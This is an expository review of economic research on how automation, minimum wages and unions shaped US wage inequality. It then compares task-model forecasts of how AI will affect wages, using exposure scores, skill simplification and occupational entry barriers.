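Suppose a job pays $135 a day and the worker could earn $100 elsewhere. A machine that does the work 30 percent more cheaply saves the employer about $40. The worker then moves to a job that produces $35 less, so the economy gains only about $5. Similarly, in the full model, cost savings from automation raise productivity by 3.0 percent, but lost rents offset 2.7 points of that gain.

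| Pay in automated jobs, above the alternative | Share of the cost savings offset | Change in productivity | Change in average real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | +1.3% | +1.9% |
| 35% | 90% | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| 50% | more than 100% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's range of 60 to 90 percent allows for different rents but not different cost savings. If the machine in the example cut costs by 50 percent, it would save $67.50, and the lost $35 would offset only about half of that. Nobody has measured the savings from software and dedicated machinery well enough to choose between these figures. The evidence that automation eliminated well-paid jobs is much stronger than the evidence that it added almost nothing to productivity.

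### New tasks

Technology also creates new tasks, such as computer-aided design and new kinds of programming and customer service. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo extended the model to include new tasks in *Tasks at work* (2025). Gaining a task raises a group's wage, just as losing one lowers it.

For the same 500 groups between 1980 and 2016, 10 percent more new tasks raised a group's relative wage by 8.5 percent and its hours of work per person by 26 percent. Losing 10 percent of its tasks to automation lowered its relative wage by 12 percent and its hours by 8.2 percent. Together, automation and new tasks explain 67 to 84 percent of the wage changes between groups. Technologies that simply make skilled workers more productive explain at most a few percent.

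Adding new tasks seems to leave automation's own share about the same. In a regression, that share is proportional to the slope. The slope here, a 12 percent wage loss for every 10 percent of tasks lost, is in line with the 2022 regressions, which gave 12 to 15 percent when Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ at 0.5. The joint range for automation and new tasks is about 15 points above the 50 to 70 percent for automation alone, but this difference is only a rough guide to the share of new tasks. If the groups that lost the most tasks also gained the fewest new ones, the split depends on which cause economists count first. These are regression shares, so they cannot be compared with the 52 percent.

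In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Stone Center, 2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues report that 18 percent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. They use census records from 1940 and 1950 and recent survey data. New work pays more because it requires expertise that few people have yet. Younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate amount of it, even within the same occupation and industry.

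New tasks therefore raise wages but probably also widen the gap between graduates and other workers. They may account for some of the pay growth at the top that the 2022 model misses. Autor and colleagues also trace new work to surges in demand in particular places and periods. Automation may cause some of these surges by making products cheaper. If so, some of the higher pay for new work is an indirect effect of automation, but a model that treats automation and new tasks as separate causes would attribute it to new tasks.

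## The lower half of the wage distribution: minimum wages, unions or technology

The gap between middle and low pay in the United States widened sharply in the 1980s, narrowed in the 1990s, changed little until the pandemic and then narrowed again. Between 1979 and 1988 the federal minimum wage fell 27 percent after inflation, and the share of men with union coverage fell from 34 to 23 percent. Economists have therefore tested whether the minimum wage and unions explain the changes in low pay.

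### Reweighting

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, estimated what the distribution of wages would have been in 1988 with the unionization rate and minimum wage of 1979. Their reweighting method counts some workers more and others less so that the sample from one year resembles the sample from another.

They illustrate the method with men who had 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of work experience. The share of these men in unions fell from 47 percent in 1979 to 35 percent in 1988. The method restores the 1979 rate by counting each union man in the 1988 sample as 0.47/0.35, or 1.34 men, and each non-union man as 0.53/0.65, or 0.82. If, for example, 10 percent of the union men and 40 percent of the others earned less than $8 an hour in 1988, then 29.5 percent of the whole group did, but only 25.9 percent would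 have at the 1979 union rate. The same weights work at every wage level, so the method shows where in the distribution unions mattered.

Real samples differ in more than union membership. The weight for a union worker with characteristics x is therefore

Pr(union | x, 1979) / Pr(union | x, 1988),

with both probabilities estimated from schooling, experience, industry and similar traits.

The minimum wage needs a different method because it applies to everyone. DiNardo and colleagues replaced the part of the 1988 distribution at or below the 1979 minimum with the matching part from 1979. If 30 percent of a group earned less than the old minimum in 1988, the calculation gives them the wages that low-paid people like them had in 1979, when many earned almost exactly the minimum. It assumes that the minimum affects nobody above it and eliminates no jobs.

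The table gives each cause's share of the widening between 1979 and 1988.

| Cause | 50/10 gap, men | 50/10 gap, women | 90/50 gap, men | 90/50 gap, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 66% | 62% | 0% | −3% |
| Unions | −26% | −4% | 34% | 17% |
| Other worker characteristics | 50% | 32% | 2% | 7% |
| Supply and demand | 11% | −5% | 27% | 56% |
| Unexplained | −1% | 15% | 38% | 23% |

The minimum wage accounts for most of the change in wage inequality in the lower half of the distribution and none of it in the upper half. The decline of unions has a negative share in the lower half, meaning that it reduced inequality there. Unions had mostly raised pay near the middle, so when they shrank, the median man's wage fell closer to the lowest wages and further behind the highest.

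The estimated effect of the minimum wage depends on whether the 1979 cutoff is $2.90 or $3.00. The legal minimum was $2.90, but DiNardo and colleagues used $3.00 because unusually many workers reported earning exactly that amount. Using $2.90 instead lowers the minimum wage's share of the widening in the lower half from 66 to 44 percent for men and from 62 to 49 percent for women. The higher figures are right if employers paid $3.00 because of the minimum, or if workers rounded up their wages in the survey.

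The shares also depend on the order in which the factors are counted. Counting supply and demand first leaves fewer people with wages low enough for the minimum wage to affect. The minimum wage's share of the rise in the standard deviation of men's log wages then falls, and unions' share rises from 14 to 21 percent. Unions and the minimum wage together explain a little under 40 percent in either order.

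Institutions also help explain changes in wage inequality in earlier years. Between 1973 and 1979, the real minimum wage and its coverage rose, and wage inequality fell. The minimum wage explains 35 percent of the fall in inequality, measured by the standard deviation, among men and 29 percent among women.

### Workers above the minimum and outside unions

A higher minimum wage can raise pay for people who already earn more than the minimum, because employers want to keep paying experienced staff more than new staff. In 1999 David Lee estimated these spillovers by using the fact that the federal minimum affects more workers in low-wage states than in high-wage ones. He concluded that the fall in the minimum's real value explained almost all the growth in the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile in the 1980s.

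In 2016 David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith objected that Lee's regressions had the state's median wage on both sides. If a survey overstates a state's median, both the minimum and the 10th-percentile wage look low relative to it, so the regression can show a link even if none exists. They corrected for this and found much smaller spillovers.

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, avoided the problem by not using the median. For each of 57 wage levels, they estimated the probability that a worker earns at least that much, given the worker's traits, the state, the year and the position of the minimum wage relative to that level. Spillovers appear as an unusually large number of workers just above the minimum, wherever it is set.

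They found spillovers about as large as Lee's for the 1980s and smaller ones later. In 1979–1988, about 37 percent of the workers who would otherwise have earned less than the minimum earned more than it. By 2000–2017, this share fell to 26 percent among women and 20 percent among men. Some apparent spillovers come from workers misreporting their pay, and partly correcting for this lowers the 37 percent to 27–29 percent. The two earlier studies may therefore disagree partly because they covered different decades.

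The table gives changes in the 50/10 gap in log points, with the part that Fortin and colleagues attribute to each institution.

| | Actual change | Minimum wage, no spillovers | Minimum wage, with spillovers | Unions, with spillovers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1979–1988 | +9.4 | +8.3 | +12.2 | −1.2 | +9.4 |
| Women, 1979–1988 | +24.6 | +13.3 | +18.8 | −0.7 | +18.1 |
| Men, 1988–2000 | −7.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
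| Women, 1988–2000 | −4.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Men, 2000–2017 | −2.7 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −2.6 |
| Women, 2000–2017 | +0.8 | −1.5 | −2.8 | −0.4 | −3.5 |

Institutions explain all of the widening among men in the 1980s and three quarters of it among women. They explain very little of the narrowing in the 1990s, when the real minimum wage was roughly constant.

Unions can also affect the pay of non-members, because non-union employers may raise wages to discourage their staff from organizing. Economists call this the threat effect. Fortin and colleagues found that when the union rate in a state's industry is one percentage point higher, non-union pay there is 0.11 to 0.15 percent higher. The effect is largest in the lower middle of the distribution and turns negative near the 80th percentile. Including the threat effect raises the contribution of union decline to the growth of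 men's 90/50 gap between 1979 and 2017 from 20 to nearly 40 percent.

The evidence for threat effects is weaker than the evidence on the minimum wage. Fortin and colleagues tried to use right-to-work laws in three Midwestern states as an outside cause of union decline, but had too little data to support a conclusion. They rely instead on controls for industry and state trends, so a shock that hurt both unions and wages in one industry in one state could be mistaken for a threat effect. They also point out that non-union firms may have to match the pay of unionized competitors, whether or not their own workers might organize.

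Government surveys did not cover union membership before 1973, so Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) collected about 980,000 responses to opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, going back to 1936 for *Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century*. Union households earned 10 to 20 log points more than similar households throughout, even though the makeup of the membership changed greatly. When unions were at their largest, in the middle of the century, their members were much less educated than other people and more often nonwhite. Higher pay for union members therefore narrowed inequality more than it would have if the members had already been better off.

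Farber and colleagues also used the legalization of unions in 1935 and the decisions of the War Labor Board, which raised membership in some states more than in others, and again found that unions reduced inequality. According to Fortin and colleagues, the direct effect of unions in this work accounts for 46 percent of the fall in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 1936 to 1968, but only 16 percent of its rise from 1968 to 2014, when unions declined.

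### Does automation fit the timing?

The Economic Policy Institute uses the timing of wage changes to argue that automation explains little of them. It generally argues that policy decisions and the weakening of workers' bargaining power held wages down, and it published its critique of the automation explanation as an appendix to a report on those policies.

In their critique, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens make three main points. First, the 50/10 gap has been flat or falling since 1987, but it should have grown if technology rewarded schooling at every level, because middle-wage workers have more schooling than low-wage workers. Second, the gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew faster after 2000, by 1.0 log point a year, while the college premium grew by only 0.13. Third, changes in an occupation's share of employment did not predict changes in its relative pay in the 1980s,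 1990s or 2000s, which undermines the idea that computers lowered middle wages by eliminating middle-wage jobs.

They also looked for signs of automation in national statistics. Investment in software grew about 16 percent a year from 1973 to 2002, but 6.5 percent a year from 2002 to 2007 and 4.2 percent from 2007 to 2016. Productivity growth slowed too, and since 2000 employment has shifted between occupations at about half the rate of 1940–1980.

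In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation adds little to productivity, so a large loss of tasks need not show up in productivity statistics. They also find that task displacement explains more of the changes in group wages after 2000 than before. A slowdown in total software investment doesn't contradict this finding, because most software does not replace workers, and slower growth from a larger base can still displace many workers.

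EPI's point about the lower half is harder to answer with these results because they cover only wage differences between groups, and much of the gap between the median and the 10th percentile is within groups. A technology-based explanation also has to account for why this gap narrowed in the 1990s, while computers were spreading.

### Technology that replaces skill

*Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality* (Danieli 2026) offers a technological explanation for changes in the lower half of the wage distribution. In its model, machines replace the skill that routine workers used, rather than the workers themselves, as in most models. Cashiers no longer need arithmetic, and office staff no longer need to memorize procedures or customers' details. A skilled cashier then has little advantage over an unskilled one, and the gap between their wages narrows.

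The model has three kinds of occupation: manual work such as services, routine work such as clerical and factory jobs, and abstract work such as management. Skill pays least in manual work and most in abstract work, so at first the least skilled people choose manual jobs and those in the middle choose routine jobs. Technology then affects wages in two phases:

1. Skill becomes less valuable in routine jobs. The best-paid routine workers lose the most, and they are near the middle of the national distribution, so the median falls relative to both high and low wages. Some of these workers move to abstract jobs.
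2. Skill eventually pays less in routine jobs than in manual ones. Routine jobs now attract the least skilled workers, so further technology lowers wages at the bottom, and the gap between middle and low pay can widen again.

This would solve three puzzles. Routine workers are spread almost evenly across the lower half of the wage distribution, so machines that hurt all of them equally should have lowered wages throughout that half, not just in the middle. The median stopped falling relative to low wages around 2000, although routine employment kept shrinking. Average pay in routine occupations fell only slightly, even though many of the jobs disappeared.

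Danieli tested the model on a survey that followed the same people from 1980 to 2017, with the equation

log wage = λ(j, t) + α(j, t) · θ(i) + ε,

which also controls for experience. Here θ is the skill of worker i, which the researcher infers from the worker's pay over many years, and α is what skill pays in occupation j in year t. The usual version of this equation sets α at 1 everywhere. Since each person's θ comes from only a few observations, Danieli uses years of schooling to average out the errors.

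The return to skill in routine jobs fell by half between 1987 and 2017, so a difference in skill worth 20 log points of wages in 1987 would have been worth about 10 in 2017. The return held steady in manual jobs and fell much less in abstract jobs. The average skill of routine workers also declined, and by 2015 it was below that of manual workers.

Lost rents could also compress pay in routine jobs, but Danieli finds that people who earn more than their colleagues in one kind of occupation tend to keep doing so after moving to another. Differences in skill explain this pattern better than rents do.

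### Splitting skewness into three parts

Earlier studies that used reweighting and related methods found that occupations explained little of the fall in middle wages. These methods assume ignorability, meaning that the distribution of wages among workers with the same observed traits does not change when their number changes. The union example above relies on this assumption because the additional union men receive the wages that union men had in 1988.

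If Danieli's model is right, the ignorability assumption fails. When skilled clerks leave, the remaining clerks are less skilled, and skill also pays less than it did. Reweighting the workers of 2002 to match the occupations of 1992 would therefore wrongly treat the clerks of 2002 as comparable to those of 1992.

Danieli instead measures the shape of the whole distribution by its skewness, the average of the cubed distance from the mean, in standard deviations. Skewness rises when wages at both ends grow relative to the middle. For any set of occupations, it splits exactly into

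skewness = average skewness within occupations + skewness of the occupations' averages + 3 × Cov(occupation's average wage, occupation's variance),

where all wages are in standardized logs. The last term is the correlation part, which grows when pay becomes more unequal in high-paid occupations and less unequal in low-paid ones.

Suppose half of all workers are clerks, split evenly between log wages 1.5 and 0.5 below the national average, and half are managers, split evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 above it. The distribution is symmetric, so its skewness is zero. Now the clerks' wages move to 1.2 and 0.8 below the average, and the managers' to 0.2 and 1.8 above. Each occupation's average is unchanged and wages within it are still symmetric, but overall skewness has risen to 0.58. All of it is in the correlation part, because wages now vary more in the higher-paid occupation.

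Between 1992 and 2002 the skewness of US log wages doubled, from 0.095 to 0.190. The correlation part accounts for 78 percent of the increase, changes in occupations' average pay for 15 percent and skewness within occupations for 7 percent. If machines had hurt all routine workers equally, most of the increase should have come from changes in occupations' average pay.

Danieli adds the first two figures and concludes that skill-replacing technology can explain 93 percent of the trend. But the 93 percent includes all changes along occupational lines, and the calculation uses no data on technology. About half of the increase in the correlation part comes from growing inequality in high-paid occupations, which is little help in explaining low pay. Danieli acknowledges that the paper does not establish causes, but cites a study by Paul Gaggl and Greg Wright of firms that a British tax incentive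 had encouraged to invest. They found that new technology narrowed wage differences among routine workers in those firms.

This account does not easily explain why many other countries lost routine jobs without the same swings in the lower half of the wage distribution. Danieli suggests that stronger minimum wages and unions there may have offset the effect of technology, which implies that institutions can affect wages as much as technology does.

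### What is left for the minimum wage

Danieli argues that minimum wages and unions can have played only a small part in the changes of the 1990s, since they do not work mainly through occupations. This argument is weaker for the minimum wage than for unions, because a wage floor compresses pay in occupations where many people earn close to it, which would add to the correlation part. Cashiers, who are very low-paid, contributed more to the increase than any other occupation. Computerized tills could have narrowed the gaps between their wages, but so could anything that raised the lowest pay, including a higher minimum wage.

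Danieli also drops the top and bottom 5 percent of wages, because errors in reported hours distort them. Fortin and colleagues estimate that only 3.9 percent of men and 6.8 percent of women in 1988–2000 would have earned less than the minimum wage without the law. The trimmed sample therefore leaves out most of the workers whom the minimum wage directly affects. Danieli reports similar but noisier results when trimming less.

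Danieli's conclusion for the 1990s has stronger support from other evidence than from the decomposition. The real minimum wage hardly changed between 1988 and 2000, and Fortin and colleagues attribute to it almost none of the narrowing of the lower-half wage gap in those years. Skill-replacing technology is a plausible cause of that narrowing, but so is the low unemployment of the late 1990s.

Danieli finds that the return to skill in routine jobs began to fall only in the late 1980s, so this mechanism cannot explain why the gap widened earlier in the decade. The minimum wage remains the best explanation for that. After 2000, both technology and the minimum wage may have mattered. Minimum wages and unions would have narrowed women's 50/10 gap by 3.5 log points between 2000 and 2017, but it widened by 0.8. Something else must have widened it by about 4 points, and technology has this effect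 in the model's second phase.

### The narrowing after 2019

Between 2019 and 2024, the real wage rose 15.4 percent at the 10th percentile and 5.8 percent at the median. The gap between them fell by almost 9 log points, reversing roughly a quarter of the widening between the 90th and 10th percentiles since 1979. Fortin and colleagues attribute a narrowing of only 1.4 points among men and 2.8 among women to minimum wages over the seventeen years to 2017. The federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009, so inflation reduced its value during the recent narrowing. Increases in state minimum wages may have contributed, but they probably don't explain the whole change.

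David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), attribute much of the rise in pay at the bottom after the pandemic to competition for workers. Employers had trouble filling low-paid jobs, and young workers without college degrees became quicker to leave for better pay, so low-paying employers had to raise wages to keep them. The gains were concentrated among people who changed employers, and pay at the bottom grew faster in states with tighter labor markets.

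This explanation implies that the narrowing should stall when jobs become harder to find. By late 2025 the narrowing had stopped, though most of it remained.

Theories based on technology can't easily explain such a rapid change, because machines and software spread gradually. In the second phase of Danieli's model, further technology hurts the lowest-paid workers, so some other force must have more than offset it after 2019. Danieli suggests that newer technologies, including generative AI, may replace skill in non-routine jobs too, and that this could help explain recent declines in inequality in several rich countries. But generative AI had barely reached workplaces by 2022, when much of the narrowing in the United States had already happened. Technology that replaces skill should also narrow pay differences among people who stay in the same occupation, whereas Autor, Dube and McGrew found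 the largest gains among those who moved to a new employer.

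## Forecasts of AI's effect on wages from task models

Economists also use task models to forecast AI's effect on wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo based their historical estimates mainly on falls in industries' labor shares and a list of routine jobs, but these forecasts cannot reuse either input. Any fall in labor shares due to AI is mostly still to come, so forecasters assume how much money AI will save on each task. They replace the list of routine jobs with exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.

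### Why the list of routine jobs does not carry over

Generative AI learns from examples, so it can do work that nobody has reduced to rules, such as explaining a policy to the public. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) used ChatGPT to classify about 19,200 O*NET tasks by whether conventional machines and software could do them without a person, and whether generative AI could. By this classification, each technology could do about a third of the tasks, but mostly in different jobs.

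| Occupation | Tasks that conventional automation could do | Tasks that generative AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 31% | 86% |
| Electrical engineers | 19% | 71% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 47% | 8% |
| Textile machine operators | 51% | 2% |

Economists who used the list of routine jobs would therefore attribute much of AI's effect to the wrong workers. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) likewise reports that exposure to language models is highest in well-paid jobs that require a degree.

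### How economists score exposure

Early scores linked AI to occupations through the abilities a job requires, the text of patents or AI's results on benchmark tests, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). The best-known scores now come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, led by a team at OpenAI. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. An occupation's score is

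exposure = Σ (task's weight in the job) × e,

where e is 1 if a language model alone could halve the time, 0 if it could not, and δ if it would need additional software. Eloundou and co-authors set δ at 0.5.

Suppose AI alone could halve the time needed for 40 percent of a job's tasks, could do so for another 40 percent with additional software, and could not help with the rest. The job's exposure depends on δ, the weight given to tasks that need the additional software. It is 40 percent with δ at 0, 60 percent with δ at 0.5 and 80 percent with δ at 1. With δ at 0.5, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. Exposure measures possible time savings, so pay in a highly exposed job could rise, fall or stay the same.

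These scores describe the AI of early 2023, but *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) documents that much policy research still uses them. It cites a study by Yin and co-authors, who had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the original scoring instructions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work.

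Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built an updated index with seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They defined AI as a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. Their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when δ is 0.5, and more when δ is 0. No data can settle the right value of δ, because it is the credit given to a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet.

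Their main index also gives more weight to models whose ratings match recorded use of Anthropic's Claude, which moves exposure toward better-paid occupations. Only 7.6 percent of tasks showed such use. Anthropic's measure counts a task only if the 2023 scores rated it feasible, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Acemoglu's forecast from 2024

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, made an early forecast from such scores. As Acemoglu explains, if AI works by cutting the cost of individual tasks, a result called Hulten's theorem gives its effect on the whole economy:

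productivity gain = (share of tasks affected) × (average cost saving on them).

The first draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution quoted in April 2024, estimated a gain of no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. Acemoglu estimated from experiments that AI saves 27 percent on the tasks it affects, so a gain of 0.71 percent implies that AI affects work costing about 2.6 percent of GDP. A later abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, lowered the maximum to 0.53 percent. Acemoglu argued that the early experiments had tested tasks that AI learns easily, and that AI would save less on tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

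Acemoglu expected AI to raise wage inequality less than earlier automation had, because its effects are spread more evenly across demographic groups, but he found no evidence that AI would lower inequality. He also expected the gap between capital and labor income to widen. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from *Economic Policy*, the journal that published his paper, adds that real wages would fall slightly for white, native-born women with little education.

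Acemoglu also showed that AI can widen inequality even if it makes low-skill workers more productive at some tasks. In the task model, this can happen when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, because the price of what these workers produce then falls faster than their output rises.

It is too early to check the ten-year productivity forecast, but AI is now far more capable than the systems on which the forecast's inputs were based. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate that with moderate progress AI could automate 22.4 percent of all tasks. If those tasks account for the same share of wages, and wages are about 60 percent of GDP, Acemoglu's formula and 27 percent saving give a productivity gain of about 3.6 percent. That is five times the original ceiling, and it excludes the time AI saves on tasks people still do.

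### Occupations that AI affects together

Fan's model shows how much it would help workers to change occupations when demand for theirs falls. It covers 306 occupations, which differ in how much they use cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. Workers who are good at one occupation tend to be good at others that need a similar mix of skills, so they move easily between similar occupations and rarely between very different ones. The model plays roughly the same role for occupations as the propagation matrix does for groups of workers.

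If all occupations were equally easy to move between, the part of a fall in demand that reaches wages would be

σ / (σ + θ),

where σ measures how strongly employers respond to relative pay and θ how strongly workers do. Fan uses 1.34 for σ and estimates θ at 3.12 from the effects of automation between 1980 and 2000. Wages would then absorb 30 percent of the fall in demand, and the rest would appear as lower employment in the occupation.

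When Fan allows for skills, θ is only 1.10 for moves between different kinds of work, but it is 4.8 among cognitive occupations, 4.4 among interpersonal ones and 2.1 among manual ones. The easier moves within each kind of work help workers less than they seem to. For example, a data analyst could easily become a market researcher, but AI can do much of that job too. Fan separates the differences in exposure into patterns and ranks them by how easily workers could escape each one. The pattern that is hardest to escape accounts for 44 percent of the variation in exposure to AI, compared with 23 percent for conventional automation.

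Between 20 and 50 percent of a change in demand reaches wages, depending on the occupation. The share is about 35 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. It is higher, at 40 to 45 percent, in some occupations that AI barely affects, where pay rises because few displaced office workers have the skills to move in. Cognitive workers whose occupation's pay falls by 40 log points recover about 27 percent of the loss by changing occupations, compared with 20 percent for workers who face an equal loss from automation.

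The effect on wages also depends on how fast the technology spreads. Automation has spread gradually since 1985, and changes in employment have absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, changes in employment would absorb less than a third at first and another third over the following decades, so wages in exposed occupations would fall sharply before partly recovering.

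Fan's model describes how a shock would spread but does not predict how large AI's shock will be. Fan assumes that a given amount of AI exposure lowers an occupation's relative pay as much as the same amount of automation exposure did. In the paper's first version, Fan states that the exposure ratings come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A wider pay gap between exposed and unexposed occupations also need not increase overall wage inequality, which would fall if economists' and engineers' pay declined relative to that of nurses and machine operators.

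### When AI makes tasks easier

The economists Althoff and Reichardt predict that AI will lower inequality. In their model, AI can make everyone faster at a task (augmentation), take over the task from workers (automation), or lower the skill it requires (simplification).

When AI simplifies a task by lowering the skill it requires, the least skilled workers gain the most productivity. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a worker whose skill is one point below a task's requirement, on a seven-point scale, is about 4 percent less productive at it. The loss is about 16 percent at two points and about 33 percent at three. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, a worker who was three points short becomes about 25 percent more productive, one who was one point short gains less than 5 percent, and one who already met the requirement gains nothing.

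Three language models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-4o, rated every O*NET task under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The ratings are predictions, because they concern AI more capable than the models themselves. In the moderate scenario, AI is predicted to save an average of 25 percent of working time, not counting the tasks it takes over, and most often to lower skill requirements by one point.

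Althoff and Reichardt use Acemoglu's 27 percent cost saving to calculate the labor share, reversing the order of the historical method. If AI takes over 22.4 percent of an occupation's tasks at that saving, their formula implies that the workers' share of the occupation's revenue falls from 100 to about 80 percent.

The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th falls by 13 percent with slow AI progress, 24 percent with moderate progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. In the moderate case, the average wage rises by 28 percent. Augmentation adds about 22 percentage points and automation 8, while simplification subtracts 3 because people learn less from easier tasks. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. The wages paid in building maintenance and construction grow the most, while those in office support shrink.

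These results assume that everyone uses AI, although less educated workers have been slower to take it up. Althoff and Reichardt use surveys from 2024 to estimate that adopting AI costs between 22 and 28 percent of a worker's output, and that the cost is highest for those who learn most slowly. With these costs included, the 90/10 ratio still falls by 15 percent in the moderate case, but the average wage rises by only 0.3 percent. The costs may already be lower. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the share of US workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 46 percent by mid-2025.

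### Lower barriers to good jobs

If AI makes expert work easier, more people can compete for well-paid jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) include this effect in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* and still find that inequality rises, because AI raises productivity most in expert occupations.

Hosseini and Lichtinger used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate the expertise that each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant, and to estimate the training needed, from about a week to five years. With AI, the share of tasks in the second-highest category, which typically take a year of training, fell from 30 to 8 percent. They define an occupation's entry barrier as the average training time for the tasks people still do. They calculate that AI raises the share of the workforce able to clear this barrier by 11 percentage points for the average occupation.

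Two occupations with the same exposure to AI can differ greatly in how many more workers would qualify for them. AI could take over a similar share of the tasks of university teaching assistants and of aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these tasks include grading and preparing course materials, which are among the more expert parts of the job, so nearly 30 percent more of the workforce would qualify. For engineers, they are mostly documentation and record keeping, so the hard tasks remain and almost nobody new would qualify. This contrast fits a general result by David Autor and Neil Thompson, described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). They found that automating the expert tasks in a job opens it to more workers and lowers its pay, while automating the simpler tasks opens it to fewer workers and raises its pay.

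The table shows inequality between occupations in the model, with wage gaps in log points.

| What AI changes | Variance of log wages | Gap between 90th percentile and median | Gap between median and 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.201 | 73 | 42 |
| Entry barriers only | 0.187 | 67 | 39 |
| Productivity only | 0.253 | 86 | 50 |
| Both | 0.230 | 79 | 45 |

Lower barriers hardly affect the best-paid occupations, because few workers are close to qualifying for them even with AI's help.

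This forecast bases its entry barriers on GPT-5.2 but its productivity gains on the 2023 scores for earlier AI, with a time saving of only 50 percent on tasks that AI alone can speed up. If newer AI saves more time in expert work, inequality would rise more than the table shows.

In a second model, Hosseini and Lichtinger follow workers as they retrain. AI cuts the average time needed to switch occupations from 1.15 to 0.89 years, which eventually lowers inequality between occupations by about 9 percent. About 80 percent of that reduction occurs within nine years. This model leaves out productivity gains, so its results do not contradict those of the first.

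The elasticity of substitution between occupations could explain much of the disagreement with Althoff and Reichardt. The table applies the standard formula, varying only this elasticity.

| Elasticity | Used by | Relative wage if an occupation becomes 10% more productive | Relative wage if 10% more people enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Althoff and Reichardt | +3.6% | −6.4% |
| 5 | Hosseini and Lichtinger | +8% | −2% |

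When the elasticity of substitution between occupations is 1.57, extra competition for good jobs matters more than higher productivity in them, and at 5 the reverse is true. The lower value has more direct evidence because it is the midpoint of two published estimates, one by Burstein and colleagues. But those estimates compare broad occupations, and buyers can probably substitute more easily among the 923 detailed ones that Hosseini and Lichtinger use. Althoff and Reichardt also count the narrowing of pay within occupations, which Hosseini and Lichtinger's model omits.

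### How the effect can change sign

As evidence for simplification, Althoff and Reichardt cite experiments in which AI helped less skilled workers most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments that compared stronger and weaker workers. AI narrowed the gap in seven, including studies of customer support, legal work and coding, and widened it in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. The paper shows that the same technology can narrow the gap at one stage of its improvement and widen it at another.

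In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker uses AI for a task only if AI does it better. In an invented example, AI can analyze data but cannot deal with clients. A strong consultant has a skill of 9 at both tasks, while a weak one has 1 at analysis and 4 with clients. Output is the square root of the product of the two skills. The last column shows the ratio of the two consultants' outputs if the tasks are harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

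| AI's skill at analysis | Strong consultant's output | Weak consultant's output | Difference | Ratio | Ratio, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

At first only the weaker consultant uses AI, and the difference between the two consultants shrinks. Once AI is better at analysis than either of them, both use it, and they differ only in how well they deal with clients. Better analysis makes skill with clients more valuable, so the difference grows again.

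Benzell and Myers measure inequality as a difference in output, but economists usually measure wage inequality in ratios. In this example the ratio falls and then stays flat. It rises again only if the tasks are hard to substitute for each other, as in the last column. That case is realistic, since Althoff and Reichardt use an elasticity of 0.49 between the tasks within an occupation.

The result also depends on whether workers who are better at one task are also better at the other. If the stronger consultant were the worse analyst, they would use AI first, and the gap would widen from the start. Benzell and Myers find that math and verbal test scores have a correlation of 0.61 among US workers and are positively correlated in every industry they examined. This fits the early experiments, in which AI was often better than the weakest workers but not the best. Those results may reverse as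 AI overtakes the best workers at some tasks but not others. The experiments also measured output in fixed jobs, so they do not show how pay changes once people switch occupations.

### What the forecasts depend on

The choice of tasks affects both the size and the direction of the forecasts. Counting exposed tasks is not enough to distinguish the teaching assistant from the engineer, so forecasters also need to know how much expertise those tasks require. They currently get this information from language models' ratings. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that ratings of how AI changes expertise are hard to validate.

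Althoff and Reichardt's wage figures compare the economy before AI with one that has fully adapted to a fixed level of it. If workers take nine years to make most of the adjustment while AI improves every few months, the economy may never reach that state, and losses during the transition could matter more than the long-run change in wages.

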